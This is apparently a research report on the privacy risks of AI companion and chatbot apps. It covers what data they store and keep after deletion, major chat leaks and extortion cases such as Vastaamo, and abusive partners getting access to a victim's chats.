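The data also cannot show how common partner abuse is in Britain. Reports of it to the charity rose more than fivefold after the first pandemic lockdown, but reports of other online harm rose by a similar proportion. Storey and Pina think that abuse itself increased. But the charity was becoming better known too, partly through television coverage and training for other agencies, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

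### What this means for intimate data

Companies that store intimate data need to plan for an attacker who knows the user and can pick up her phone. Freed and colleagues argue that conventional security planning does not anticipate such an attacker. A company could keep its servers secure and still expose a year of a user's private conversations to a husband who knows her passcode.

In partner abuse, stolen passwords, shared devices and coerced access matter more than sophisticated hacking. In the helpline cases, victims reported unauthorised remote access almost four times as often as spyware, and that comparison leaves out much of the monitoring by abusers who live with the victim and look at their phone. Strong server security is still necessary because it protects users from strangers and leaks.

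A better password helps if the abuser has been guessing the old one, but it helps much less if the app stays signed in, he owns the device, or he can frighten the victim into unlocking it.

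## What companion products store and how long they keep it

What a thief or an abusive partner can learn from a companion AI product depends on what the company has kept. A single message can be stored in several places, and deleting the conversation may remove only the copy the user can see.

### Following one message

Suppose Ruth, the invented teacher, writes to Theo late one night that she has kissed a colleague and can't tell her husband. Her phone sends the message to the company's servers, which generate Theo's reply and save both in a chat log. Brigham and colleagues found privacy policies for 27 of their 30 companion apps, and in 19 of these the company said it collects users' conversations with their companions. Others were vaguer. CHAI, for instance, says it collects personal information that users "voluntarily provide" when they take part in activities on its service.

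If the app has a memory feature, it may also save a short note, such as "Ruth kissed a colleague and is hiding it from her husband". *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose companion had saved notes about the user's social anxiety and the effects of a traumatic experience. The user asked the chatbot to delete everything, got an unsympathetic reply and closed the account.

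Safety checks may create another copy of a user's messages. Jupi AI's documentation describes filters that detect and block messages about suicide, and a company that wants its staff to review such messages has to store them. It is unclear how many companion apps keep messages for review. Brigham and colleagues cite a worker's account suggesting that people help to generate and moderate some companion conversations. More information is available about general chatbots. According to *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026), a comparison of four assistants by the website Intelligibberish, Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default but may keep them for up to three years if human reviewers have seen them.

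The company probably has a backup too, because businesses routinely copy their databases in case of failure. If so, Ruth's message would stay in the backup until the company overwrote that copy.

The message may also become training data. In nine of the policies Brigham and colleagues read, companies explicitly reserved the right to train AI models on what users write or upload. Another 14 policies used looser wording, such as "improving our services". Outsiders can't tell whether a company has trained on a particular message, and if it has, deleting the chat does not undo the training. A trained model is unlikely to repeat one message word for word, so an extorter would probably get more from the stored training files, where the text may still be readable.

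### What may remain after deletion

Ruth could delete the chat, the character or her whole account. Deleting the chat may have the least effect. Another Reddit user in Azam and colleagues' study cleared a chat's history, turned off the companion's automatic messages and archived the conversation, but the chatbot still tried to restart it on most days. The notifications show that the character was still active, but they don't prove that the company had kept the old text. Some apps have no separate way to clear a chat. A Nomi user told Ma and colleagues that he had to delete the character to get rid of the history, which is a much harder choice for someone attached to it.

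ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records a clause that lets Character.AI keep popular characters after their creators delete their accounts. If Ruth had published Theo and written details of her own life into his description, those details could stay online.

Deleting the account should remove the most data. In *How do I delete my account*, Replika promises to permanently remove the user's profile, chat history, photos and links. But one woman in Ma and colleagues' study kept getting promotional texts from a romantic AI app after deleting her account, so somebody still had her phone number. If a user is hiding the app from a partner, such a text could reveal it.

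Users make some of the copies themselves. Of the 14 platforms that Ma and colleagues examined, five let users archive chats inside the app and four let them export the full history. A file exported to a laptop stays there even if the company deletes its own records.

| Copy of the message | How well established | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Documented in most policies | The full text, if the app clears it only with the character or account |
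| Memory entry | Documented in several apps | Inferred: the note may outlast the chat if the app stores it separately |
| Safety-review copy | Reported for Gemini, inferred for most companion apps | The reviewed messages, possibly for years |
| Backup | Inferred from ordinary business practice | The full text until the company overwrites it |
| Training data | Policies permit it, but use of any one message is unknown | Inferred: the text in training files and its effect on the model |
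| Published character | Documented for Character.AI | The character and any personal details in its description |
| User's export or screenshot | Documented in interviews | Everything the user saved |

### Why the products keep so much

People pay for a companion that remembers their dog's name and asks how the job interview went, so the company has to store those details. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used products such as Replika and Character.AI, and several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees moved his companion to a new platform but left the old chats in place because they felt like part of her body. Erasing data sooner would leave less for a thief to steal, but many users would see it as damage to the relationship.

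People can also disclose more when a companion app remembers what they have already told it. Chiu and Foote's participants described feeling seen or heard when the chatbot recalled earlier conversations, and some shared more than they had intended. One participant, who thought of ChatGPT as a "very intelligent box", was more careful with it than with a companion that seemed to have an identity.

Companies also have a financial interest in keeping records of users. Rauh and colleagues found misleading claims about characters' abilities, including that they had "infinite" memory. Paradot told a new user that it was creating memories, then showed an advertisement for a paid upgrade when the user tried to look at them. A user who doesn't upgrade can't inspect that record. Replika's companion keeps a "diary" of its imaginary life, and the researchers thought that some entries prompted users to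 reveal more about themselves.

A memory feature can turn scattered remarks into a profile. Ruth might name her school in January, mention the colleague in April and complain in September that her husband is away every Thursday. A reader of the chat log would have to find these remarks among thousands of messages about lesson plans and television, but a list of memories might show all three on one screen, and a search for "husband" would find the relevant ones. Only six of the 14 platforms in Ma and colleagues' study let users edit memories. One interviewee was uneasy that he couldn't erase selected memories, and another said it would be frightening if the companion suddenly used his real name.

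### What the apps collect

Brigham and colleagues chose their 30 apps from the 489 they had found. They took the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the most-reviewed 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%. One researcher tested the apps in December 2025, using a fixed script of nine messages, and coded their policies in January 2026. The sample overrepresents popular apps, so its counts are not estimates for all 489.

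Many apps collect personal details before the first conversation. At sign-up, 23 asked for more than a name and age, 16 asked for gender or pronouns, and seven asked about sexual or romantic interests. Some gave users in-app currency for further details. Linky AI rewarded users for uploading photos and giving their height, weight and occupation, while PolyBuzz offered a large discount on its currency to people who linked a credit card.

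Eleven policies warned users not to put personal information in their chats, or to do so only if they agreed to its use. Tolan calls its companions "friends", but its terms forbid users to submit anything containing personal data. Few people could treat a companion as a friend and follow that rule, and the warning mainly shifts responsibility to the user.

App store privacy labels are unreliable. Character.AI's label listed 18 types of data in Apple's store but seven on Google Play. Fantasia AI's listed 12 and zero. The stores define their categories differently, but that can hardly explain a difference between 12 and zero. Apple also has a category for sensitive information, which includes sexual orientation, but only one of the apps that asked about orientation or sexual interests declared that it collected such information.

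Age checks can make a record easier to trace. When Brigham and colleagues tested Character.AI, it offered optional age verification through an outside company that used a face scan or photograph and an identity document. It now requires outside age verification before people can chat with companions. A user who chose a false name for the account may therefore have to give the verification company a real one. A leak that exposed both records could link the two names.

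### Photographs of other people

Users also upload pictures of people who have never used the product. Fifteen of the 30 apps let users put an uploaded image in a companion's profile, and eight let them use one as a reference for generating new pictures. Two had a setting to preserve the face in the uploaded image. Three apps let users give a companion a voice cloned from a recording. On one app, the researchers found a companion with the name and photograph of a real social media influencer.

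Brigham and colleagues judged that 14 apps could closely reproduce a real person's appearance from a photograph. Five of those also let users control the companion's body or clothing, or generated nude or "spicy" images. The researchers considered these five the most likely to produce fake sexual images of real people, based on what the features appeared to allow. They did not try to make such images, for ethical and legal reasons.

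An uploaded photograph can harm both the user and the person pictured. Suppose Ruth had based Theo's face on the colleague she kissed. Anyone who opened her account would learn who he was, and he would have had no say in whether the app stored his picture. A malicious user could also upload a former partner's photograph to create an image for blackmail.

### What the policies allow

Rauh and colleagues read the terms and privacy policies of five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They found that Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use data for "any purpose", although European data protection law requires companies to specify why they are collecting it. They also found that neither app gave users the information about their rights that the law requires.

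HiWaifu's terms left it unclear whether the company shared messages with outsiders, and Paradot's left it unclear whether users could control tracking. Neither company explained its legal grounds or how users could object. The policies were also ambiguous about whether the companies could train AI models on conversations. Researchers compared these faults to the ones that led Italy's regulator to fine Replika's owner.

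Four of the five companies, all except Replika, also said they could change their terms immediately and without notice. The terms a user reads before confiding in a companion may therefore be different a year later.

These findings come from reading documents, so they don't show what the companies do with the data. A company may handle chats more or less carefully than its policy suggests. But a vague policy makes it hard for a user to show that the company has broken a promise.

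### Mozilla's 2024 review

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in early 2024 and gave all of them its privacy warning label. It could confirm only one as meeting its minimum security standards. Five of the 11 accepted weak passwords, in some cases just "1".

In its review, Mozilla counted 54% of the apps as not letting users delete their personal data. That figure includes apps that gave the right to delete only to people in places with strong privacy laws. Mozilla also warned that a right to delete "personal data" might not cover conversations. Romantic AI stated in its terms that communication through the chatbot "belongs to software".

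The review's best-known figure is an average of 2,663 trackers a minute. A tracker is third-party code that reports someone's use of an app to another company. Romantic AI accounted for most of the total, with 24,354 in a minute, and the next highest app had 955. If the average covers all 11 apps, the other ten averaged about 490. The numbers presumably count each time the tracking code was active, since no app is likely to contain 24,000 separate trackers.

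Deletion seems to have become more available since then, at least according to the companies. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) said that users could not delete messages without deleting the whole account, and that even this did not guarantee erasure. Replika now promises to permanently remove the chat history when someone deletes an account. In Brigham and colleagues' sample, the developers of 12 of the 17 apps with Google Play labels said that users could request deletion, including all seven from the most-reviewed group. Four said that users could not, and one did not specify. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not send any deletion requests to check them. The developers of three of the 17 apps also said that they did not encrypt data on its way to the company.

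The two studies examined different apps in different ways, so their percentages do not measure a trend. Mozilla's password and tracker figures describe only those 11 products as of early 2024.

### Current retention and deletion terms

The retention terms of general chatbots matter just as much. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University, examines the privacy policies of leading US developers and warns about the risks of keeping chats indefinitely. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*, says that six companies use what people type to improve their models and that only some let consumers opt out.

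ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy* found no maximum retention period in Character.AI's terms, only broad reasons for keeping data, such as legal obligations and enforcing agreements. Terms.Law, an online assessment of Character.AI's documents, advises anyone who has published a character to ask specifically about that character when requesting deletion.

| Product | Written terms | Source and date |
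|---|---|---|
| Replika | Deleting the account permanently removes the profile, chat history, photos and links | Replika, July 2026 |
| Character.AI, user data | No stated maximum retention period | ConductAtlas, undated |
| Character.AI, published characters | Popular ones may stay active after account deletion | ConductAtlas, May 2026; Terms.Law, July 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 30 days | Intelligibberish, February 2026 |
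| Gemini | 18 months, which the user can change; up to three years after human review | Intelligibberish, February 2026 |
| Claude | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Intelligibberish, February 2026 |

Only the Replika entry comes from the company itself. The figures for the three general chatbots come from a single website and are less certain. The 30 days for ChatGPT is probably how long the company takes to erase a chat after the user deletes it, since users can still read undeleted conversations that are much older.

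Anthropic keeps Claude conversations for 30 days or five years, depending on one training setting. Character.AI's training setting varies by where the user lives. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, people in the UK and the European Economic Area can opt out of training, but only for new content, so opting out does not withdraw their earlier conversations.

Terms like these can change at any time. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 1 July 2026 Character.AI added, removed or reworded ten sentences in its privacy policy, which has about 300. The visible changes mostly concerned advertisements and product features, but a user would have had to compare the two versions to find that out.

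### Trusting the chatbot and distrusting the company

Many users talk about the chatbot as a discreet friend and the company as a possible threat. One of Chiu and Foote's participants thought Replika was more private than a person because there was "no risk at all" of it telling somebody. Another said they worried more about the company than about the technology. One woman in Ma and colleagues' study felt safe with AI but disliked people who took screenshots of her chats to gossip about her. Another, who was hiding her AI companion from her husband, trusted it more than she trusted her best friend.

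A chatbot has no mutual friends to tell about a user's affair, but the company that runs it can still find out. Replika's *Privacy Policy* names Luka, Inc. as the data controller, the company that decides how and why to use personal data. Replika's App Store page promises that conversations are private and that the company does not share them with third parties. A user could easily misread this as a promise that nobody stores the conversations.

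The companion's friendly manner can also affect how people judge the company. A Nomi user told Ma and colleagues that he trusted the business because it was small, its staff seemed genuine, and he had talked to its chief executive, who insisted that the data was encrypted. Rauh and colleagues found that Nomi was one of the two companies in their review that claimed the right to use data for any purpose. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading the data, but it does not limit what a company does with data it can decrypt.

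Studies of Reddit users show how intimate the records become. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts and 4,401 comments from a Replika forum in *I tell him everything that I do*, and found that people told the app about their personal lives, mental health and sexual preferences. Azam and colleagues collected 2,909 posts from 79 forums over a year. Some people treated their chats like a diary, and one compared stored memories to being under surveillance at home while talking with friends. Azam's team searched for words such as "privacy" and "delete account", so their sample largely leaves out people who never think about privacy.

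As precautions, some of Chiu and Foote's participants used false names or separate email addresses, and several withheld photographs. They doubted that they could later take back what they had shared. One assumed that a delete button existed but that the company would "keep a copy on their side of things", though this assumption is not evidence of what the company does.

Another participant felt free to write anything in text because she thought nobody could trace it back to her, whereas a company could identify her from a photograph of her face. A few anonymous messages may be untraceable, but a long record tends to reveal who wrote it.

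## Leaked companion chats and extortion by strangers

Since 2024, several companion apps have leaked sexual chats and requests, sometimes with the user's email address attached. People reported extortion attempts after one of these leaks, but it was unclear whether the extortionists had read anyone's chats. The clearest proof that stolen confessions can be used to blackmail individuals comes from Finland, where a hacker demanded money from nearly 28,000 psychotherapy patients in 2020.

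### The main leaks

Muah.ai let people create "uncensored" sexual partners and promised them encrypted communication. In September 2024 a hacker stole its database. The technology news site 404 Media saw the data, and its article *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* describes prompts that revealed users' sexual fantasies and were linked to email addresses. *Muah.AI Data Breach* lists 1.9 million addresses and was published by Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether a known breach includes their email address. According to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024), the hacker got in easily and described the site as open-source projects "duct-taped together". Muah.ai's administrator blamed competitors for the hack.

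Imagime Interactive, the Hong Kong developer of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, left a server that carried users' messages open to the internet without a password. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, discovered the server. heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* dates the exposure from the end of August to mid-September 2025. The leak ended after the researchers reported it, but someone else may have found the server first, as Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) points out.

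Chat & Ask AI is a general chatbot app that passes users' messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher could open 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some had asked the chatbot about suicide or how to make illegal drugs. The developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. Security researchers have known about this mistake for years, and 404 Media says it is still common. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* adds that the leak exposed users of Codeway's other apps.

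In April 2026, someone posted a database from MyLovely.AI, an "AI girlfriend" service, on a dark web forum. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) describes the database's contents but not how the poster got it.

| Product and date | Cause | People affected | Content | Identifiers attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai, September 2024 | A hacker exploited a weakness in the site | 1.9 million email addresses | Prompts, many of them highly sexual | Email addresses, many apparently with real names |
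| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, August–September 2025 | A server open to anyone | Over 400,000 | 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos, and purchase records | IP addresses and device identifiers, but no names or email addresses |
| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | Misconfigured storage | Over 25 million | 300 million messages, in complete chat histories | A separate file for each user; email addresses not confirmed |
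| MyLovely.AI, April 2026 | Unknown | 106,362 | 113,000 explicit prompts, plus images and videos | Email addresses, user IDs and a small number of Discord and X usernames |

These totals are a poor guide to how much leaked about each person. Chat & Ask AI's users averaged about 12 messages each in the database, while users of Chattee and GiMe averaged more than 100. Just under 70,000 of the MyLovely.AI prompts came with a user ID. Even if each of those came from a different person, more than 36,000 of the service's users had no prompt in the files with their ID attached.

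### What an extorter could do with each leak

An extorter needs access to a record, a way to link it to a person, a way to expose it that would hurt that person, and a threat the person will believe.

Muah.ai's data met all four conditions for extortion for at least some users. The hacker had a copy, many email addresses seemed to contain real names, an extorter could quote a user's own prompts as proof, and the addresses provided a way to contact people. 404 Media tried to contact dozens of people in the database, including some whose prompts discussed sex with children, and Malwarebytes says that none replied.

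Those prompts made the possible harm unusually severe. A person who had written one would have a strong reason not to report blackmail to the police. Even users who had written nothing similar might fear that a spouse or employer would see their address in the database and assume the worst.

The leaked Chattee and GiMe chats were intimate and long enough to make a threat convincing, but harder to connect to a person. An IP address usually leads to an internet provider or a household, not a named individual. Malwarebytes warns that attackers could match the leaked IP addresses and device identifiers with data from earlier breaches. A user could also have revealed their identity in a message or photograph. According to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*, purchase records showed that some users had spent thousands of dollars on their virtual partners.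 An extorter could use these records to choose victims with money, and some users might have been hiding the spending from a partner.

The only person known to have accessed the Chat & Ask AI data is the researcher, who took a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files also held timestamps, the name each user had given the chatbot and the model they had chosen. None of these details includes the user's name, so an extorter would have to identify people from what they had written about themselves. The potential harm also varies much more than it does with a sex chatbot, because many people use a general assistant for nothing more sensitive than recipes and homework.

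Anyone who found the forum post could get MyLovely.AI's data, which tied prompts to accounts and included the resulting images. The images were AI-generated and showed somebody else's body or no real person's, but a user could still be ashamed of having asked for them. For the few people whose Discord or X usernames leaked, an extorter might also threaten to send the material to their online friends.

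Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* describes a similar leak in March 2026. The leak exposed 144,000 email addresses with display names, prompts and a stated preference for either "female" or "trans" content. An extortionist could threaten to tell a user's family about that preference without quoting any of the prompts.

Have I Been Pwned classes the Muah.ai, MyLovely.AI and Cuties AI breaches as sensitive, so only the verified owner of an email address can check whether it appears in them. This stops a colleague from looking somebody up on the service, but people who have the stolen files can still search them.

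### Why a smaller leak can be more dangerous

Chat & Ask AI exposed more than 200 times as many people as MyLovely.AI, but an extortionist could use the MyLovely.AI data much sooner because it includes email addresses, which help identify users and can be used to send them threats. The extortionist could email all 106,362 users without reading any prompts, or include each person's own prompt to make the message more frightening.

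An extortionist with 25 million chat histories and no addresses would first have to find people who had identified themselves, then work out how to contact them. Ruth, the invented teacher, would be at risk because she talked to Theo for a year and named her school. Someone who had sent a dozen messages about car insurance would probably be impossible to trace and not worth tracing.

Email addresses connect one leak to another. The address Ruth uses for a companion app may appear in an online shop's stolen records next to her full name, phone number and home address.

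The size of a leak still matters, because if only 1% of Chat & Ask AI's users had given enough detail to identify themselves, that would be 250,000 people, more than twice the number in the whole MyLovely.AI database. These people are also getting easier to find. A language model can search millions of messages for names and workplaces far faster than a person can, so a missing email address protects users less than it did a few years ago. This is an inference from what the models can do, and the reports on these leaks do not describe anyone using a model this way.

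### People who had never used the app

FlirtAI is a dating-advice app that suggests what to write next, based on screenshots that users upload of their private conversations. Cybernews found more than 160,000 of these screenshots in unprotected online storage. Daily Security Review's *iOS Wingman App FlirtAI Exposes 160,000 Private Chat Screenshots* identifies the developer as Buddy Network, a company in Berlin.

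TechRadar's *AI ‘wingman’ app leaks 160,000 screenshots of private chats* explains that the people most at risk were those the app's users were chatting with. They had not chosen the app and had probably never heard of it. Many were presumably teenagers, since most users seem to have been. The app also encouraged users to upload the other person's dating profile, which could give an extortionist a face and a first name to go with the messages.

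FlirtAI's terms allowed users to upload a screenshot only if everyone in it had agreed. TechRadar doubts that many people followed this rule, because asking a date for permission to get AI advice about them would defeat the purpose of the app.

These victims can do very little to protect themselves. They have no account to delete or password to change, and the company may have no way to warn them. The same is true of the friends and lovers whom companion users mention in their chats.

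### Reports of extortion after the leaks

On 11 October 2024, two days after its first article on the Muah.ai breach, Malwarebytes added that people were reportedly using the data for "active extortion attempts". It said it was not yet known whether the attempts used information about users' activity on the site or only the leaked addresses. Deccan Herald attributes the claim to a social media account, so the extortion remains unconfirmed.

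A bluff like the webcam emails requires only leaked email addresses. In July 2026, scammers used addresses from breaches at companies including Amtrak, the US passenger railway, and Hallmark, the greeting card company, according to Malwarebytes' *Sextortion scammers are exploiting ShinyHunters data leaks*. ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, says the senders claimed to have accessed the recipient's device and demanded $2,000 in Bitcoin. They posed as ShinyHunters, the extortion group that had published the addresses. The group denied involvement.

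A Muah.ai user could therefore have received a threat from someone who had never seen the user's prompts. The threat would be much harder for that user to dismiss than for an Amtrak customer, because the sender's guess about the user's secrets would be close to the truth. A message that quoted a prompt would show that the sender had seen it, but the published reports do not reproduce such a message.

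Later coverage contains warnings of extortion but no reported victims. In October 2025 Malwarebytes said that a criminal could easily use the Chattee and GiMe data for sextortion, and in April 2026 it told MyLovely.AI users to expect sextortion and doxxing. A search found no later confirmed case of a stranger blackmailing somebody with that person's leaked companion chats.

This may mean that such blackmail is rare, or that victims keep quiet about it, as many victims of image abuse do. A victim who goes to the police may also not know which company leaked the information.

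### The Vastaamo case

Vastaamo provided psychotherapy across Finland to nearly 50,000 clients, including children, over its lifetime. Some came with work stress or relationship problems, and others had suicidal thoughts. Their therapists' notes ranged from a bare record of a visit to detailed descriptions of the patient's condition and treatment. *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), the judgment of the Western Uusimaa District Court (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus), is the most complete official account of what happened to those notes.

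From November 2017 to March 2019, outsiders could open Vastaamo's patient database without a password. The court found that Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker, scanned the internet for vulnerable servers and found the database. On 26 November 2018 he copied it over a connection lasting less than four minutes. Kivimäki argued that he had not been looking for Vastaamo in particular and did not know what the scan would turn up, but the court held that this made no difference to his guilt.

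Vastaamo learned of the theft 22 months after it happened, when its chief executive and two of its system architects received an email on 28 September 2020 from someone who had a copy of the database. Two days later the sender demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about €366,000, and threatened to publish the patients' records. Vastaamo refused and reported the demand to the police, who took over the correspondence. The extortionist sent the records of individual patients to prove that the threat was real.

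On 21 October he announced the theft on an anonymous forum and put 100 patients' records on a hidden website. He said he would add 100 more each day until the company paid, and he added the next 100 the following day. He also searched the files for people whose records might be especially valuable, using Finnish words including those for "police", "politician" and "famous". He then posted the email addresses of police officers who appeared in the database.

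On 23 October he meant to publish another batch of records but uploaded the contents of his own server directory, including the patient database. The files stayed online for an hour and 41 minutes. Police downloaded enough of them to begin tracing the servers behind the crime, which eventually led them to Kivimäki.

The following day, the extorter emailed nearly 28,000 of the patients directly. He demanded €200 in bitcoin within 24 hours or €500 within three days, and threatened to publish their personal details and therapy records. Each email contained a separate payment address, and twenty people paid.

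According to the court's chronology, the hacker first published records to put pressure on the company and contacted the patients only after that failed. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reverses this order, saying that the records appeared online after many patients had refused to pay.

If each of the 20 patients who paid sent one of the two sums demanded, the extorter received between €4,000 and €10,000, a small fraction of what he had wanted from Vastaamo. Fewer than one recipient in 1,000 paid, probably partly because the records had already been online and patients could see that paying might not keep them private.

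The low payment rate is a poor measure of the harm. Newsday reported that about 24,000 people filed criminal complaints. The court treated the 20 completed extortions as legally the most serious crime, but said that the publication of the records and the attempted extortions were worse from the victims' point of view. In June 2026 Finland's Insurance Court increased 11 victims' compensation for suffering, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026).

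On 30 April 2024 Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus sentenced Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison. It convicted him of:

- one aggravated data breach
- one attempted aggravated extortion, against Vastaamo
- 9,231 counts of aggravated dissemination of private information
- 20,745 attempted aggravated extortions of patients
- 20 completed aggravated extortions of patients

Kivimäki denied everything and appealed. In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal upheld all the convictions and raised the sentence to six years and 11 months, MTV Uutiset reports. The Record says the court took one month off the seven-year maximum because he had reached compensation agreements with some victims.

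Finland's Supreme Court refused Aleksanteri Kivimäki permission to appeal on 13 July 2026, which made his convictions final. He had been free since the previous autumn, and police issued a wanted notice so he could serve the rest of his sentence. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported that his lawyer thought he was abroad. MTV Uutiset reported before the appeal ruling that prosecutors had also charged a man living in Estonia with helping in the attempted extortion of Vastaamo.

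### How closely companion leaks resemble these cases

The Vastaamo case is strong evidence that a stranger with a database of private confessions may threaten the people in it one by one. It also shows that the threat can come long after the theft. If someone copied Chattee's messages in September 2025 and waited as long as Kivimäki did, they would make the first demand in the summer of 2027.

A therapy database is easier to exploit than many companion databases because a clinic has to know who its patients are, while a companion user can often sign up with a nickname. A therapist's notes are also harder to deny than a chat log. But a year of chats can be far more detailed than a therapist's summary, and it is in the user's own words.

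The 2015 breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, is a closer match for the "AI girlfriend" leaks in one respect, because being a customer was itself the secret. Business Insider's *Ashley Madison users are now receiving blackmail demands in the post* reports that several users received emails threatening to expose them unless they paid in bitcoin. Later, a security researcher heard from a reader who had received a demand by post. A letter sent to the victim's home could itself expose them if a spouse opened it.

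Hackers had made the Ashley Madison data public, so paying one blackmailer did not stop others from using it. The same applies to the MyLovely.AI database. An extortionist could contact its users with only an email address and the name of the service, and paying would not remove a user's record from other copies of the file.

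## When a partner reads, demands or uses the chats

A partner usually doesn't need a leak or technical skill to read someone's AI chats. The chats may be open on a shared computer, or behind a password the partner already knows. People have described reading a partner's chats in both ways, though not in relationships they called abusive. The concern about abusive partners rests mostly on research into how they use phones, texts and photographs.

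### How a partner gets in

Lindsey Hall's phone died late one night while she was sending a work email, so she picked up her sleeping boyfriend's computer. He had previously given her the password. She opened ChatGPT to check the email's tone and saw one of his old conversations in the sidebar, titled "relationship issues and uncertainty". She found almost two months of messages in which he criticised her appearance and her past and asked whether he loved her.

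Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* includes Hall's account and that of a 21-year-old whom the magazine calls Claire. Claire lived in Canada and her boyfriend in England. He had once shared his email address and password so she could help organise his inbox. The same details opened his ChatGPT account, where his latest question was "How do I explain the breakup?"

Both are first-person accounts of ordinary relationships in trouble, and neither woman threatened anyone. But an abusive partner could get into the chats just as easily. Claire's boyfriend had shared his password for one purpose and probably never considered that it also gave access to his chats.

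*Divorcing?*, an advice page from the law firm Weinberger Law Group, warns that a former spouse may still have access through cloud backups, shared passwords or family computers. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and lists 28 methods abusers use, including physical inspection of a device, fingerprints and other biometrics, recovery questions, shared cloud storage and shared phone plans. The list has no separate entry for chatbots, but most of these methods would work on a chatbot account.

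| Route | What the partner may get | Evidence for AI chats |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked phone | Everything the signed-in app displays | Inferred from studies of phone checking |
| Known or reused password | The full history, from anywhere | One first-person account (Claire) |
| Shared or borrowed computer | The full history, if the browser is signed in | One first-person account (Hall) |
| Shared cloud account or family phone plan | Backups, payment records or sign-in codes | Lawyers' warnings and inference |
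| Forced handover | Everything, with the victim watching | Documented for phones and passwords, inferred for chats |
| Screenshots | Selected passages, which survive deletion of the chat | Inferred |

Claire could not have signed in if her boyfriend had changed his password, but a new password does little when a partner forces someone to hand over the chats. Screenshots let a partner keep what he saw after he loses access, and choose which messages to keep. He could save the message in which Ruth, the invented teacher, says she can't stand her children's noise, and leave out the next one, in which she says how much she loves them.

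### Years of thought in one sitting

Most chatbots save conversations to the user's account on the company's servers, so the same history appears on every device where the user signs in. The app typically lists old conversations under short automatic titles and lets the user search them. These features also let a partner with ten minutes of access find a conversation about the marriage, as Hall did by accident.

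Chats also contain things that a partner would not find in texts or emails. Ruth's texts to her sister show what she decided to say, while her chats with Theo may include the angry draft she never sent, the three explanations she considered, and the reasons she gave for staying. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), Michael Price, a lawyer at the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, makes a similar point about police searches: "There's no guessing at what your thought process is."

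That probably overstates how well a chat shows what somebody believes. People often write to a chatbot when they are upset, and they may be trying out a thought that they soon reject. Hall's boyfriend blamed "relationship anxiety" and said he had not meant what he wrote. She told Bustle that she no longer knew what was real. A jealous partner is unlikely to assume that the writer didn't mean it.

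### What a partner can do with the chats

The simplest use of the chats is to shame the person who wrote them. Hall read the most hurtful lines back to her boyfriend, which was an understandable reaction. An abusive partner could do the same with a sexual fantasy or an account of childhood abuse, every week for years.

A partner could also threaten to show the chats to the victim's family or employer. None of the published accounts described here involves such a threat, but it is a reasonable inference because survivors and professionals in Freed and colleagues' New York study described abusers threatening to expose intimate photographs and an HIV diagnosis, and people tell AI companions both kinds of secret.

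A spouse who finds romantic chats may treat them as an affair. Landymore, a writer at the technology site Futurism, relays a Wired report that more spouses are citing a partner's AI companion as grounds for divorce. This account is second-hand and gives no count, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. In an abusive relationship, the accusation could matter more than any divorce claim, because the abuser may use it as a reason to take his partner's phone or forbid her to see friends.

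Another partner might use the chats to argue that the writer is mentally unstable. If she once asked a companion whether her children would be better off without her, the question would sound terrible to a judge, even if she was exhausted when she wrote it and felt better the next day.

The most dangerous thing an abusive partner can find is a plan to leave. Claire found out that her boyfriend planned to break up with her before he had told her. This led to an angry phone call and a breakup, which he said her snooping had made happen sooner. A violent husband who found such a plan in Ruth's chats could stop her from leaving or follow her, at a time when abuse often gets worse anyway.

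### When a survivor asks a chatbot for help

A survivor may have good reasons to ask a chatbot for help. It is available at any hour, costs little or nothing and has no connection to her family. Specialist help with technology abuse is scarce, and Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics for it in the United States. But her questions create a record of her fears and plans, possibly on a phone that her partner checks.

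A person who asks a chatbot for help leaving a partner may also get bad advice. Ungless and Sastry (2026), in *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, studied people who used chatbots while ending relationships, drawing on English-language conversations in two existing datasets. They concluded that the chatbots' advice put people at risk of harm, particularly those trying to leave a violent partner. Their exploratory analysis illustrates the danger with real conversations but does not establish how many people received dangerous advice or were hurt after following it.

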